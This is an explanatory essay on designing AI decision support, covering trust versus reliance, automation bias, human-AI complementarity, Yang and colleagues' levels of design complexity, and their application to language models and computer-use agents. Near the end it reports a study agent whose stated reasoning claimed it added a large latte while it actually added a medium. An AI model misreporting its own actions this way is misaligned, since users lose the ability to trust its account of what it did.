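# Why human-AI interaction is hard to design, and how uncertainty and explanation affect trust in AI decision support

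## What AI decision support is, and how trust differs from reliance

In AI decision support, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, doctors can consult programs that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital, and judges can consult programs that estimate whether a defendant will offend again (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). A person makes the final decision partly because law or ethics may forbid leaving it to a machine, and partly because the AI makes mistakes. Designers can measure how often the AI was wrong on past cases, but they cannot fully foresee which future cases it will get wrong, so someone has to judge the advice in each case. Researchers in human-AI interaction study how people judge this advice and what designers can show on the screen to help them.

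Breast cancer screening in Germany is one example of AI decision support. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists who could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software labels more than half of all examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. On the rest it shows nothing at first, and the radiologist reads the images unaided. If she finds nothing wrong in an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. She then looks again and accepts or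 rejects the alert.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. They accepted it 1,077 times, just under half, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women. Radiologists also went against the software by sending 8,032 examinations to the group discussion although the AI had labelled them normal, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

The advice in this case amounts to "look again". An interface can add a sign of how sure the AI is, such as a number, a colour or a word like "probably". It can also explain why the AI gave this particular answer, which researchers call a local explanation, as opposed to an account of how the whole model works. Some mammography tools already have rudimentary versions of both. One pictured in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie,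 outlines suspicious regions and gives each a suspicion score. Such displays are easy to misread. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, and that a highlighted region shows where the software found something but not why.

Confidence scores and explanations are meant to help a person tell good advice from bad. A low score, or an explanation that makes no sense, should lead the person to check the advice more closely. Whether people do so has to be tested, and deciding what to measure takes some care.

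### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, distinguishes trust from reliance, although the two are nearly the same in everyday speech. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if it goes badly. Reliance is a behaviour, what she then does with the advice she receives. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people follow the advice.

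Lee and See use a framework from social psychology to describe several steps between trust and reliance. A person forms beliefs about a machine from her own experience, its reputation and its display. Those beliefs shape her attitude, which shapes whether she intends to use the machine, and she acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. She may also trust the controller but work manually because she trusts herself more.

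Imagine two radiologists who see the same alert. The first thinks highly of the software and says so on a questionnaire, but she is sure of her own reading and rejects the alert. The second thinks the software is poor but accepts the alert because his hospital requires a written justification for every rejection. She trusts the software more, but he relies on it more. Lee and See describe research with a pattern similar to hers, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as the second radiologist does.

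Some writers define trust differently. The most widely used definition that Lee and See found, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Others use the word for the behaviour itself. Lee and See object that workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so a researcher who treats behaviour as trust will confuse the effects of these factors with those of trust.

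### Appropriate reliance, and the two ways to miss it

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Knowing that a radiologist accepted an alert is therefore not enough to judge whether she should have. The definition that Raees and Papangelis favour emphasises the person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

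Overreliance is following wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting right advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate diagnosis that could have saved the patient. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse of automation in 1997. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and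 so lost much of their potential benefit.

Counting how often people accept AI advice cannot separate good reliance from bad. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Presumably many of those were false alarms and some were not, and only rejecting the correct alerts is underreliance. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that there is also no correct acceptance rate to aim for. Researchers have therefore devised measures that take account of whether the advice was right.

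### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A designer who finds that people ignore good advice may want to make the AI seem more trustworthy, which is not hard. Lee and See review findings that cool colours and a balanced layout raise people's trust in an interface, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures. None of these features makes the advice more accurate. If they raise acceptance, nothing limits the increase to cases where the advice is right, so the designer replaces underreliance with overreliance.

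Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who trusts it completely follows it every time and makes the same 20 mistakes. A second person has heard that the AI is right 80% of the time, so she follows it in 80 cases, which she picks at random. On average, she follows 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so she gets 68 questions right. Her level of trust matches the AI's accuracy, but she gets 12 fewer questions right than the person who always follows it. To get more than 80 right, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, and for that she needs some way to tell them apart.

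Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They want trust to match what the machine can do and to vary with its performance, since the same system may do well in some conditions and badly in others. Trust does not reliably correct itself. People monitor a highly trusted machine less closely, so their trust may keep growing even if faults occur now and then. People who distrust a machine leave it switched off, so they have little chance to learn that it works.

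### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two older lines of research document the two failures, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily and to disregard evidence against them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described it first and medical researchers found it later. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British screening readers, most of them with many years of experience, to read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, to read them again with an AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Leaving a cancer unmarked was enough to lower detection, even though the AI had not pointed the readers to anything false in those cases. The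 researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so these figures don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

This problem remains even when the machines improve. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists a "lumberjack effect" among its general findings: more automation improves results while everything works, but it also makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails.

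Algorithm aversion is the tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In most of their five studies, participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether to stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. The model was more accurate in each of these studies. People who had watched it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. People were much more forgiving of human forecasters, whose errors were larger.

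The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after each practice forecast, so they could see the model's errors, and then asked them to choose once between the model and the human. A radiologist decides one case at a time, and if she and the AI miss the same cancer, she may not find out for years. It seems plausible that people abandon a machine when they see its errors and rely on it too much when they don't, although neither experiment tested this directly. Designers therefore risk worsening one problem when they try to fix the other. For example, a prominent warning that the AI makes mistakes might reduce overreliance but increase underreliance by just as much.

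### When a team beats the person and loses to the AI

Whether pairing a person with an AI is worthwhile depends on what the pair is compared with. Bansal and colleagues use the term "complementary performance" for a person and an AI together doing better than either alone, which other researchers call "synergy". Many teams do better than their weaker member alone but not better than their stronger one.

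Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations from an AI had improved people's decisions. In one, participants predicted which income category a person belonged to. People alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 73%. Working with the AI therefore raised people's accuracy by eight points, but leaving the task to the AI would have raised it by ten. The team's answer can differ from the AI's only when the person overrules it. So if all three faced the same cases, people rejected the AI's right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones, by two cases in every 100. The gap between the AI and the team was wider in a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the team 75%. In every study that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI alone did better than the team.

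A human-AI team may fail to outperform both partners because the person judges the AI's advice poorly, or because there are too few cases where she could improve on it. She can do so only when the AI is wrong and she could be right, and such cases may be scarce when the AI is far more accurate than the people it advises. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes teams that outperformed both partners, but by only 3 to 4%, because there were few cases that just one of the two could handle.

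Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar conclusion by mathematical argument. They argue that high accuracy on both sides is not enough for synergy, and that one partner must be able to spot and correct the other's errors. They also report a "dominance trap" in clinical data, in which people can lose the habit of correcting an AI that has a strong advantage, and the team then loses corrections it needed. Pairing a person with a model is therefore not enough reason to expect a benefit. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites advice from Rastogi and colleagues to look for a concrete source of benefit, such as information that only one partner has. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may know something that the images do not show.

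Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with the help of a language model scored about 10% higher than either people or the model alone, whichever did better. A conventional planning algorithm supported the work in all three cases.

Even when a person with AI support performs worse than the AI alone, that is not always a reason to remove the person. Eisemann and colleagues compared radiologists with and without AI support. After statistical adjustment, the supported group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the unsupported group, without calling more women back. The study did not test the AI alone, so it cannot establish complementary performance. But the German programme requires two radiologists to read every examination, and as long as that rule stands, the relevant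 comparison is with radiologists working without AI.

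## Yang and colleagues on why AI is hard to design with

The viewer that the German radiologists used shows no alert until the radiologist has read the images herself. User experience (UX) designers usually choose details like this order, what the alert looks like and what the radiologist must do to reject it. Their job is to work out what a product should do for people and how people will operate it. They typically sketch many ideas, turn a few into cheap mock-ups, watch people try them and then revise. This lets them discard bad ideas before anyone pays to build them.

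Many designers find that these habits work poorly when the product contains AI. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*. AI systems make errors that nobody predicted, which annoy users and sometimes harm society. But designers routinely work with complicated technology and limit its unintended consequences, so the researchers asked what, if anything, makes AI different. Qian Yang, the lead author, pursued the same question in a doctoral dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020).

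### Five difficulties and a definition

Yang and colleagues first gathered the difficulties that earlier researchers had recorded, which fall into five groups. Designers struggle to understand what AI can and cannot do, and to imagine new uses for it. Prototyping is hard because a realistic test may require the team to release a working AI system. Shaping the interaction is also hard and raises ethical worries. Finally, designers have trouble working with AI engineers. They may not find any, and when they do, the two professions often lack a common language and a shared way of working.

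*Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning* (Yang, Scuito and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey which found that designers typically joined projects towards the end, after others had decided what the product would do. The survey described design teams as "simply putting lipstick on the pig".

Earlier researchers had also proposed remedies, such as teaching designers more about the technology, helping them explore data, building tools for playing with AI and judging its output, and inventing design processes for AI. Yang's dissertation argues that researchers first need to find out what makes these systems hard to design, because nobody had established this. Yang and colleagues also observe that most earlier research focused on how AI works, with much less on what it can do, which is what designers mainly need to know.

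Researchers disagree about what counts as AI. To explain why it is hard to design with, Yang and colleagues defined it as systems that interpret external data, learn from it, and use what they have learned to achieve specific goals through flexible adaptation. This definition includes a simple face detector but excludes a program whose rules were all written by hand, however sophisticated the program is.

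Within that scope, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which people had sketched and prototyped AI products. The cases came from their own design projects, studies of professional designers, and a workshop and a course in which they taught UX design. They then looked for a few properties that could explain the difficulties across all these cases and arrived at two, which they call capability uncertainty and output complexity.

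### Capability uncertainty

Capability uncertainty is designers' uncertainty about what an AI system can do and how well it will perform in use. This uncertainty changes during a project.

It is greatest at the start, when a designer is still asking what AI could offer. Existing products are only a partial guide, because AI can do more than anyone has yet put into a product. If no app does what she has in mind, it may be impossible, or nobody may have tried it.

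A designer can learn what many other technologies do by experimenting with them, much as a craftsman gets to know a piece of wood. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021) compares AI with the radio tags used in travel cards and shop labels. Before inventing anything, a designer can test how strong a tag's signal is, how much information it holds and how fast a reader can pick that up. But the AI for a new product does not exist until someone has decided what the product should do, so the designer has nothing to experiment with while she makes that decision.

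Experienced designers have found a way around this. Yang, Scuito and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had spent at least four years designing products with machine learning, nine of them on products with more than a billion users. Almost all said they knew very little about how machine learning works, and they did not think this held them back. They relied on simple ideas of what it can do for a user, such as "recognize intent", and attached each idea to familiar examples like autocorrect, spam filters or Clippy, the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. One designer carried several voice assistants around to compare how they responded to the same instruction. The designers who knew the most examples seemed the most successful.

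Designers can learn from examples what has worked elsewhere, but these designers went to data scientists to learn whether a new idea was feasible. Designers at companies with many data scientists saw frequent demonstrations of new capabilities. Those with less access to data scientists appeared to consider fewer alternatives and to rely on familiar forms such as recommendations and reminders.

Uncertainty falls once the team has a working system. The engineers can run it on cases they have set aside and see how many errors it makes and what kinds. The designer then knows roughly what the AI can do for her problem.

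She still doesn't know how it will perform for the people who use it, in the places where they use it. Yang and colleagues consider this fundamental to the user's experience and hard to anticipate. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in the laboratory. It may get half the words wrong for a man with a strong regional accent who talks to it while the tap is running. The 95% figure is correct, but it is an average over test recordings and doesn't predict how well the recogniser will work for him.

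Because of this last kind of uncertainty, the person who receives AI advice has to judge it case by case. A confidence score or an explanation is meant to give that person, when they make the decision, information that the designer did not have when designing the screen.

### Output complexity

Output complexity depends on how many different outputs a system can produce and how hard they are to foresee or simulate. A designer sketching a face detector has only four situations to consider, because the picture either contains a face or doesn't, and the software either finds one or doesn't. Two of these situations are errors, and she can decide what the user should see in each.

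Yang and colleagues contrast such systems with driving-route recommendations and with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A route planner that covers only 1,000 places has 999,000 possible pairs of start and destination, even ignoring traffic. A designer cannot sketch them all, so she has to pick a few and hope that they resemble the rest. Her selection will probably miss errors such as a route that sends a lorry under a low bridge. Still, every output is a line on a map, so she can design one screen that fits all of them.

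People can ask Siri for anything, in any words, and it may respond with a sentence, a phone call or a list of restaurants. It may also answer a question the user did not ask. Sketching and prototyping get harder as the possible outputs multiply, and the hardest part is probably imagining the errors. A designer can list the ways a face detector fails, but for a voice assistant she would have to think of misunderstandings that have not happened yet.

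Output complexity and randomness are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) cites Yang and colleagues for the point that an AI's outputs can be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may produce different results. This randomness makes design harder because the designer can't rely on seeing the same behaviour twice, but a system can be complex in Yang's sense without it. A route planner may always give the same answer under the same conditions and still have far more possible answers than anyone can sketch. A program that tosses a coin, by contrast, is random but has only two possible outputs.

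### The four levels

Yang and colleagues use the two attributes to sort AI systems into four levels of design complexity. They discuss the lowest and highest levels in detail.

Level 1 systems, which Yang and colleagues call probabilistic systems, learn from a self-contained dataset and produce a small, fixed set of outputs, as in face detection or hate speech detection. The researchers see no particular difficulty at this level in understanding what the AI can do, thinking of feasible uses, prototyping or working with engineers. Designers can use their ordinary methods. In her dissertation, Yang says that current methods work best at this level, for discovering problems and for checking whether a design has solved them.

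The hate speech example fits Level 1 a little awkwardly. The detector's output is simple, since it either flags a post or leaves it alone. But people invent new insults and quote old ones to condemn them, so a detector that did well on its dataset may do badly on next year's posts. The dissertation describes Level 1 systems as having "known capability". That seems right for what the team can measure before release but too strong for what users will encounter, which Yang and colleagues themselves describe as hard to anticipate.

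Level 4 systems go on learning from new data after release, and their output is open-ended. Yang and colleagues call them evolving, adaptive systems and give search engines, newsfeed rankers, recommender systems and automated email replies as examples. At this level, four of the five difficulties they collected from earlier research appear in full. Consider a newsfeed ranker, the program that decides which posts a person sees first on a social network:

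- Nobody can say with confidence what it will reliably do, or when and how it will fail.
- New uses for so complicated a tool are hard to imagine.
- A test today may not hold next month, because the ranking changes as people use it.
- The designer and the engineers have to work out together how it will change, how to limit its biases and errors, and how to detect errors from what users do. A user who scrolls past a post may have found it irrelevant, or may have read all she needed in the headline.

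Levels 2 and 3 lie in between, and Yang's dissertation calls them "intermediate". The two attributes suggest two kinds of system that belong there. A translation program that learned once from a fixed collection of texts has fixed capabilities, but it can produce endless different sentences. A spam filter that keeps learning from what people mark as junk has only two outputs, but its behaviour changes over time. Yang and colleagues group Levels 3 and 4 as systems that live and change with their users, so the translation program would presumably be Level 2 and the spam filter Level 3.

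If that is how the middle levels work, the single scale from 1 to 4 hides the fact that the two programs are hard to design for different reasons. The translation program's designer can't foresee its outputs, while the spam filter's designer knows both possible outputs but not which one a given email will receive a year from now. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a five-level scale of technical autonomy that treats a system's capacity to adapt and the unpredictability of its outputs as separate dimensions, so a system can adapt to new data and still be deterministic. Rating the two separately would help a designer choose a method more than a single number would.

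### Why simulators fail at the upper levels

Designers often test an AI product before the AI exists by simulating the AI. One way is to use a rule-based simulator, a mock-up that follows rules the designer wrote. For a face detector, she might load ten photographs and set the mock-up to mark the face correctly in eight, miss it in one and mark a lampshade as a face in the last. She can then watch how people react to each error. Yang and colleagues find such simulators effective for Levels 1 and 2 but not for Levels 3 and 4.

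At Level 4 the simulator fails for two reasons, one for each attribute. The designer can write rules only for outputs she has thought of, so the mock-up will never surprise her in the way the real system will. Her rules also stay fixed, while the real system changes in response to its users. When people click on angry posts, a newsfeed ranker may show more of them. People then see an angrier feed, click on different things and perhaps write angrier posts themselves, and the ranker learns from all of this. This loop may take weeks and involve thousands of people, so it won't appear when six volunteers try a mock-up for an afternoon.

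The second reason also explains why a simulator could fail for a Level 3 system even when the system has few outputs, if the spam filter is a fair example. The first reason, though, raises some doubt about how well a simulator works at Level 2. A designer could write rules that produce a handful of bad translations, but only ones she expects. She could use the simulator to test whether the screen is clear, but she would learn little about how people cope with a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing.

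Another way to fake an AI is to have a hidden person play its part, which designers call Wizard of Oz. Lingua Franca's *Prototyping AI with Humans*, a page from a design handbook, recommends it as a cheap and quick way to test an AI product without waiting for engineers. The person can improvise, so nobody has to script every response, which avoids part of the problem of output complexity. But a person playing a voice assistant understands what people say and makes human mistakes. The designer therefore learns whether people want an assistant that works, but much less about what they will do with one that makes machine errors. One person also can't imitate a feed that learns from everyone who reads it.

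Industry practitioners describe similar problems. Microsoft's *How to better design AI* says that sketches and quick prototypes can't always meet the demands of AI products, partly because these products depend on abstract interactions such as understanding language, and partly because they change as they adapt to users. It adds that AI systems often violate well-known usability principles. One is consistency, the principle that the same action should have the same result, which a system that keeps learning will eventually violate.

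Yang and colleagues suggest that designers treat Level 3 and 4 systems as living, sociotechnical systems, meaning that the software and its users shape each other and have to be studied together. They point to earlier research on prototypes for sharing knowledge at work. How people use such a system depends on what their colleagues put into it and how the organisation runs, and all of this changes over time. In the abstract of an award talk, *SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award* (2021), Yang compares this change of view to the one researchers made when computers spread from the desktop into everyday surroundings, and sees new opportunities for ethnographic research, in which researchers observe people in their daily lives.

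This is more a direction for research than a method designers could use now. If a team can discover a system's errors only by releasing it, users have to suffer those errors in order to reveal them, which mock-ups avoid. A newsfeed company may accept this when the error is a poor recommendation, but a hospital could hardly accept it when the error is a poor treatment.

### A heart-pump aid and a text generator

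Yang's dissertation illustrates each extreme with a project. The Level 1 project, described in *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019), was a decision aid for doctors who implant heart pumps. The pump partly takes over the work of a failing heart, and for many patients who can't get a transplant it is the only chance of a longer life. But many patients die soon after the operation, so predicting how a patient will fare could help doctors choose whom to operate on.

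Almost all such decision support tools had failed in hospitals over the previous 30 years, and healthcare researchers mostly blamed a poor fit with clinical work rather than poor predictions. Earlier fieldwork at three hospitals had found that doctors regarded most patients as textbook cases and felt no need for a computer's help. They made decisions on ward rounds, in corridors and in meetings, rarely in front of a screen. Senior physicians made the decisions while nurses and coordinators used the computers, and the physicians trusted their colleagues' suggestions far more than a program's.

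So the designers put the AI's predictions in slides that physicians already looked at. Hospitals in the United States that implant these pumps must discuss patients in meetings that include several professions, and somebody has to prepare the slides. The new tool would generate them automatically from the patients' medical records. The top right corner of each patient's slide would show a small line chart of the predicted chance of survival, along with the most likely causes of death.

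The designers hoped that people would ignore the chart when it matched the physicians' view. If it didn't, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior physician might feel some pressure to explain the decision. A junior doctor with doubts could point to the chart without claiming to know better than her superior. The designers wanted the chart to slow the decision down only when the AI's output and the physicians' view differed, because one of them must then be wrong.

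They tried the design at three hospitals, A, B and C. They interviewed nine senior physicians and eight other clinicians, each for at least an hour. In meetings at two of the hospitals, a physician presented a case with the chart on display. The responses suggested that clinicians would be more likely to come across such a tool, and to accept it, than one they had to seek out. The visits also revealed obstacles that measuring the model's accuracy would not. At hospital A, most people sat too far away to read the projected display and worked from bulky printouts. Physicians at hospital B did research on risk models for these pumps, but called themselves "very minimalist" about using a model in their own decisions.

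The researchers couldn't find out whether the chart improved decisions. No hospital would let them show predictions for patients whose treatment was still undecided, because the slides might influence a life-and-death decision. Privacy rules kept them from using real records, so they asked two clinicians to invent patients. The clinicians found it very hard to make up a typical patient with dozens of test results, and instead combined and disguised parts of several former cases. Busy staff agreed to look at only one version of the design, which ruled out the usual rounds of revision.

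The project fits Yang's account of Level 1 fairly well. The output was a line on a chart, which the team could draw without a finished model, and they found most of the problems through fieldwork and interviews. Access to hospitals, patients' data and a hierarchy of physicians slowed the work, but the team would have faced the same obstacles with a tool that had no AI. "No particular challenges" therefore means no challenges that come from the AI. The design may still be difficult, and doctors may still not use it well.

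In the Level 4 project, Yang investigated how natural language generation, software that writes text, might help authors say what they mean. The number of possible sentences has no practical limit, and whether a sentence is good depends on what its author meant, which a designer can't know beforehand. A sentence may be grammatical and even elegant but make a point the author would reject. A simulator with a few prepared suggestions would miss this problem almost entirely, because whether those suggestions fit an author's intentions would have nothing to do with how the real software works. Yang concludes that the project shows the limits of widely used design methods. Language models and the agents built on them have since made such systems common, so they are an obvious test of the whole account.

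### Is AI uniquely difficult?

Yang and colleagues based the four levels on cases that came largely from their own projects, studies and classes. They derived the two attributes from these cases and then used the attributes to explain the same cases. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, and it gives designers and engineers words for problems they may have felt but not named. But it can't show how common each difficulty is or that the two attributes cause it. A better test would be to have people assign levels to a set of projects without knowing how the projects turned out, and then check whether those at higher levels had more trouble.

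Later researchers have adopted these terms. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) uses both attributes to explain why AI needs new kinds of interaction, and *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (2023) cites Yang and colleagues on how hard it is to understand what a model can do. These citations show that the terms are useful, but they don't test the claims behind them.

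Calling AI "uniquely" hard to design with requires a comparison with other projects, but Yang and colleagues collected only AI projects. Shukla, Bui and Parsons (2025), in *Coping with Uncertainty in UX Design Practice*, studied uncertainty in UX work generally and traced it to shifting priorities among stakeholders, team dynamics, scarce resources and implementation constraints, all of which can arise in projects that don't involve AI.

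Several of the experienced designers whom Yang, Scuito and colleagues interviewed also saw little that was special about AI. They said that "ML is just like JavaScript", meaning that they had learned to work with machine learning much as they had with any other interactive technology. Their comfort may partly reflect how they were selected. The researchers recruited them through former students and personal recommendations, and looked for people who had helped make widely adopted products, so designers who had tried machine learning and given up had little chance of being included.

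Even these designers said that machine learning projects differed from others. The projects took much longer, some of them more than four years. The designers developed the design together with data scientists instead of handing a finished one to a technical team, and they continued to change it after release based on data from users. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* gives a reason for this closer contact. Software teams normally divide the work so that each group can do its part independently, but this may fail for AI. The designer of a calendar app can specify that tapping a date opens that day, and the engineers can build it. But if she specifies that an app should recognise skin cancer, the team will find out how well it does so only after training the model.

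When ordinary software surprises its designers, it has usually departed from what somebody intended, as when a calendar opens the wrong day, and a programmer can normally find the fault and correct it. But a hate speech detector that flags a harmless joke may be working exactly as its makers built it, with no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining it on such jokes may cause it to miss real abuse. The designer therefore has to plan for errors that will remain in the finished product. This seems to be the most solid difference between AI and other software, and it applies even at Level 1, where Yang and colleagues report no particular challenges.

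The two attributes, however, are not confined to AI. An online forum with no learning algorithm can fill with content its designers never imagined, and its character changes as members come and go. By turning to research on workplace knowledge-sharing systems for ideas about Levels 3 and 4, Yang and colleagues implicitly concede that some other software shares the difficulties of the hardest AI. They also hold that Level 1 AI poses no special design challenge. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that many AI systems combine open-ended output with behaviour that changes without anyone editing it, and that common design methods work poorly for such systems.

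The levels also measure only how hard a system is to design, which is a poor guide to how well people will rely on it. Screening software that marks suspicious regions on a mammogram has a fairly small range of outputs and is easy to mock up. If it stops learning before hospitals install it, it belongs at or near Level 1. Yet in Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they used the software than when they worked without it.

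## How the account applies to language models and agents

Yang and colleagues published their four levels in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast collection of text to predict what comes next, so it can write an answer to almost any request. Its learning is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which the developer normally leaves unchanged after release. Level 4 systems have open-ended output and keep learning from new data. A language model with fixed weights only partly fits Level 4, because it has open-ended output but doesn't keep learning.

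### Where a language model belongs

A strict reading of the definition excludes such a model from Level 4. It would presumably belong at Level 2 with the translation program, where designers can supposedly test their ideas with a mock-up that follows hand-written rules. But nobody could write rules to imitate a program that may have to explain a tax form, write a limerick and find the fault in a spreadsheet. Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design*, uses text-generating software to illustrate Level 4, although such software need not learn anything after release. The example fits designers' experience of Level 4 better than it fits the definition.

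Designers of language model products face only some of the Level 4 difficulties. They struggle to anticipate what the model will do reliably, even though its weights stay the same, because people can ask it for things that nobody has tried. Output complexity causes much of the capability uncertainty in these products, although Yang and colleagues treat the two as separate sources of difficulty. A team can't list what a system is able to do without knowing what it might produce.

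A language model with fixed weights and settings is easier to test than a Level 4 system. A team can repeat last month's test and expect a similar spread of answers, whereas a newsfeed ranker may have changed since then. Such a model therefore belongs at the top of the scale for output complexity but near the bottom for change after release. A single number from 1 to 4 cannot express both, which strengthens the case for rating them separately. Teams need many varied test cases when outputs are complex, and monitoring after release when the system keeps changing.

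The level also depends on whether one rates the model or the whole product. A chatbot may store notes about its user or search the web, and its developer may replace the model with a newer one. Each of these changes the answers, even though the original model's weights stay the same. A chatbot that draws on last month's conversations adapts to its user, so the product is closer to Level 4 than the model inside it is.

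### Designing with a model that already exists

Before language models, designers often had no working AI to try while deciding what a product should do. Now they can test an idea on a working model the same afternoon. Subramonyam, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, watched 39 practitioners do this in the summer of 2023. In each of 13 sessions, a designer, an engineer and a product manager had about an hour to prototype a tool that writes marketing copy. They did so mainly by writing prompts, the instructions given to a model.

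Most teams started with an existing advert and worked backwards to a prompt that would produce something similar. A few began with a bare request to see what the model would produce. Teams soon saw behaviour they had not planned for. In one session, the model invented prizes for a competition advert, including basketball-team joggers that the product manager wasn't sure existed.

Teams could not always work out what the model could do by looking at real output. One designer changed the age of the target audience, saw little difference and concluded that the model did not understand age. The engineer suspected that the examples in their prompt were confusing the model and suggested removing them. The designer also said that an early version worked but "we didn't really understand why", and would have felt more comfortable releasing something with defined parameters.

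The teams also had fewer ways to fix a problem. A company that trains its own model for one task can retrain it on different data. These teams mostly reworded the prompt, changed the examples or adjusted settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Adding examples often helped, but it could also make the results too similar. One product manager noticed that every new advert resembled the only example the team had supplied. A team that judges its prompt on such adverts may miss problems that appear when a customer advertises a different product.

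These practitioners could start with less uncertainty than the designers Yang and colleagues described, because they could try the model immediately. But an hour of trials covers very little of what customers will ask, so much of the uncertainty remains at release.

### Agents that act on a screen

Computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out requests by clicking and typing in websites and apps as a person would. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) write that both of Yang's difficulties persist with generative AI. Capability uncertainty remains because people often expect too much of the AI or don't know what it can do. Output complexity is "more pronounced" because the output can be any text or image. They take both points from earlier research and did not measure them, but their own studies supply examples.

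Acting in sequence makes the output more complex still. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each step, a ten-step task has ten billion possible paths. A wrong click also changes the page on which the agent takes its next step. If a shop moves a button on its website, an agent with fixed weights may fail next month at a task it can do today. The four levels have no obvious place for a system that does not learn but works in a changing environment.

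Liang and colleagues reviewed 11 agents and interviewed eight practitioners to list what a designer has to decide. The 21 entries fall into four groups: how users make requests, what the agent shows of its work, how users control it, and what they expect of it. Researchers studying earlier software agents in the 1990s and 2000s had already discussed most of the first three groups. They had paid less attention to how people form accurate expectations of an agent, which is capability uncertainty as users experience it.

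To check the list, the researchers asked 20 people to book holiday rentals and shop online with an agent that was secretly a researcher. The list already covered everything that came up. This is fairly weak evidence that the list is complete, since a person playing an agent will mostly make the mistakes the researchers thought of.

They then studied prototyping with real agents. Practitioners had told them that building even one agent for a demonstration took a lot of engineering, so they made a tool, AgentUXlab. A designer connects boxes such as "plan", "act" and "confirm" into a flow chart, adds conditions like asking permission before anything risky, and runs a working agent on a real website. Fourteen employees of a technology company each had 30 minutes to design an agent for a coffee chain's site, using an account with payment details.

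Several participants changed their minds once they ran their designs. One had made the agent report as much as possible about every action and found that it produced "way too much text". Another had made the agent ask for frequent input, then decided this was too much work for the user. The second participant also hid the agent's actions to avoid overloading people with information, and so didn't notice that it had put four croissants in the cart. Half of the participants at some point lost track of whether their agent was running, stuck, finished or waiting for them.

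Showing the agent's reasoning did not always help. When the participant with the croissants asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large, so anyone who checked the reasoning and not the cart would have missed the error.

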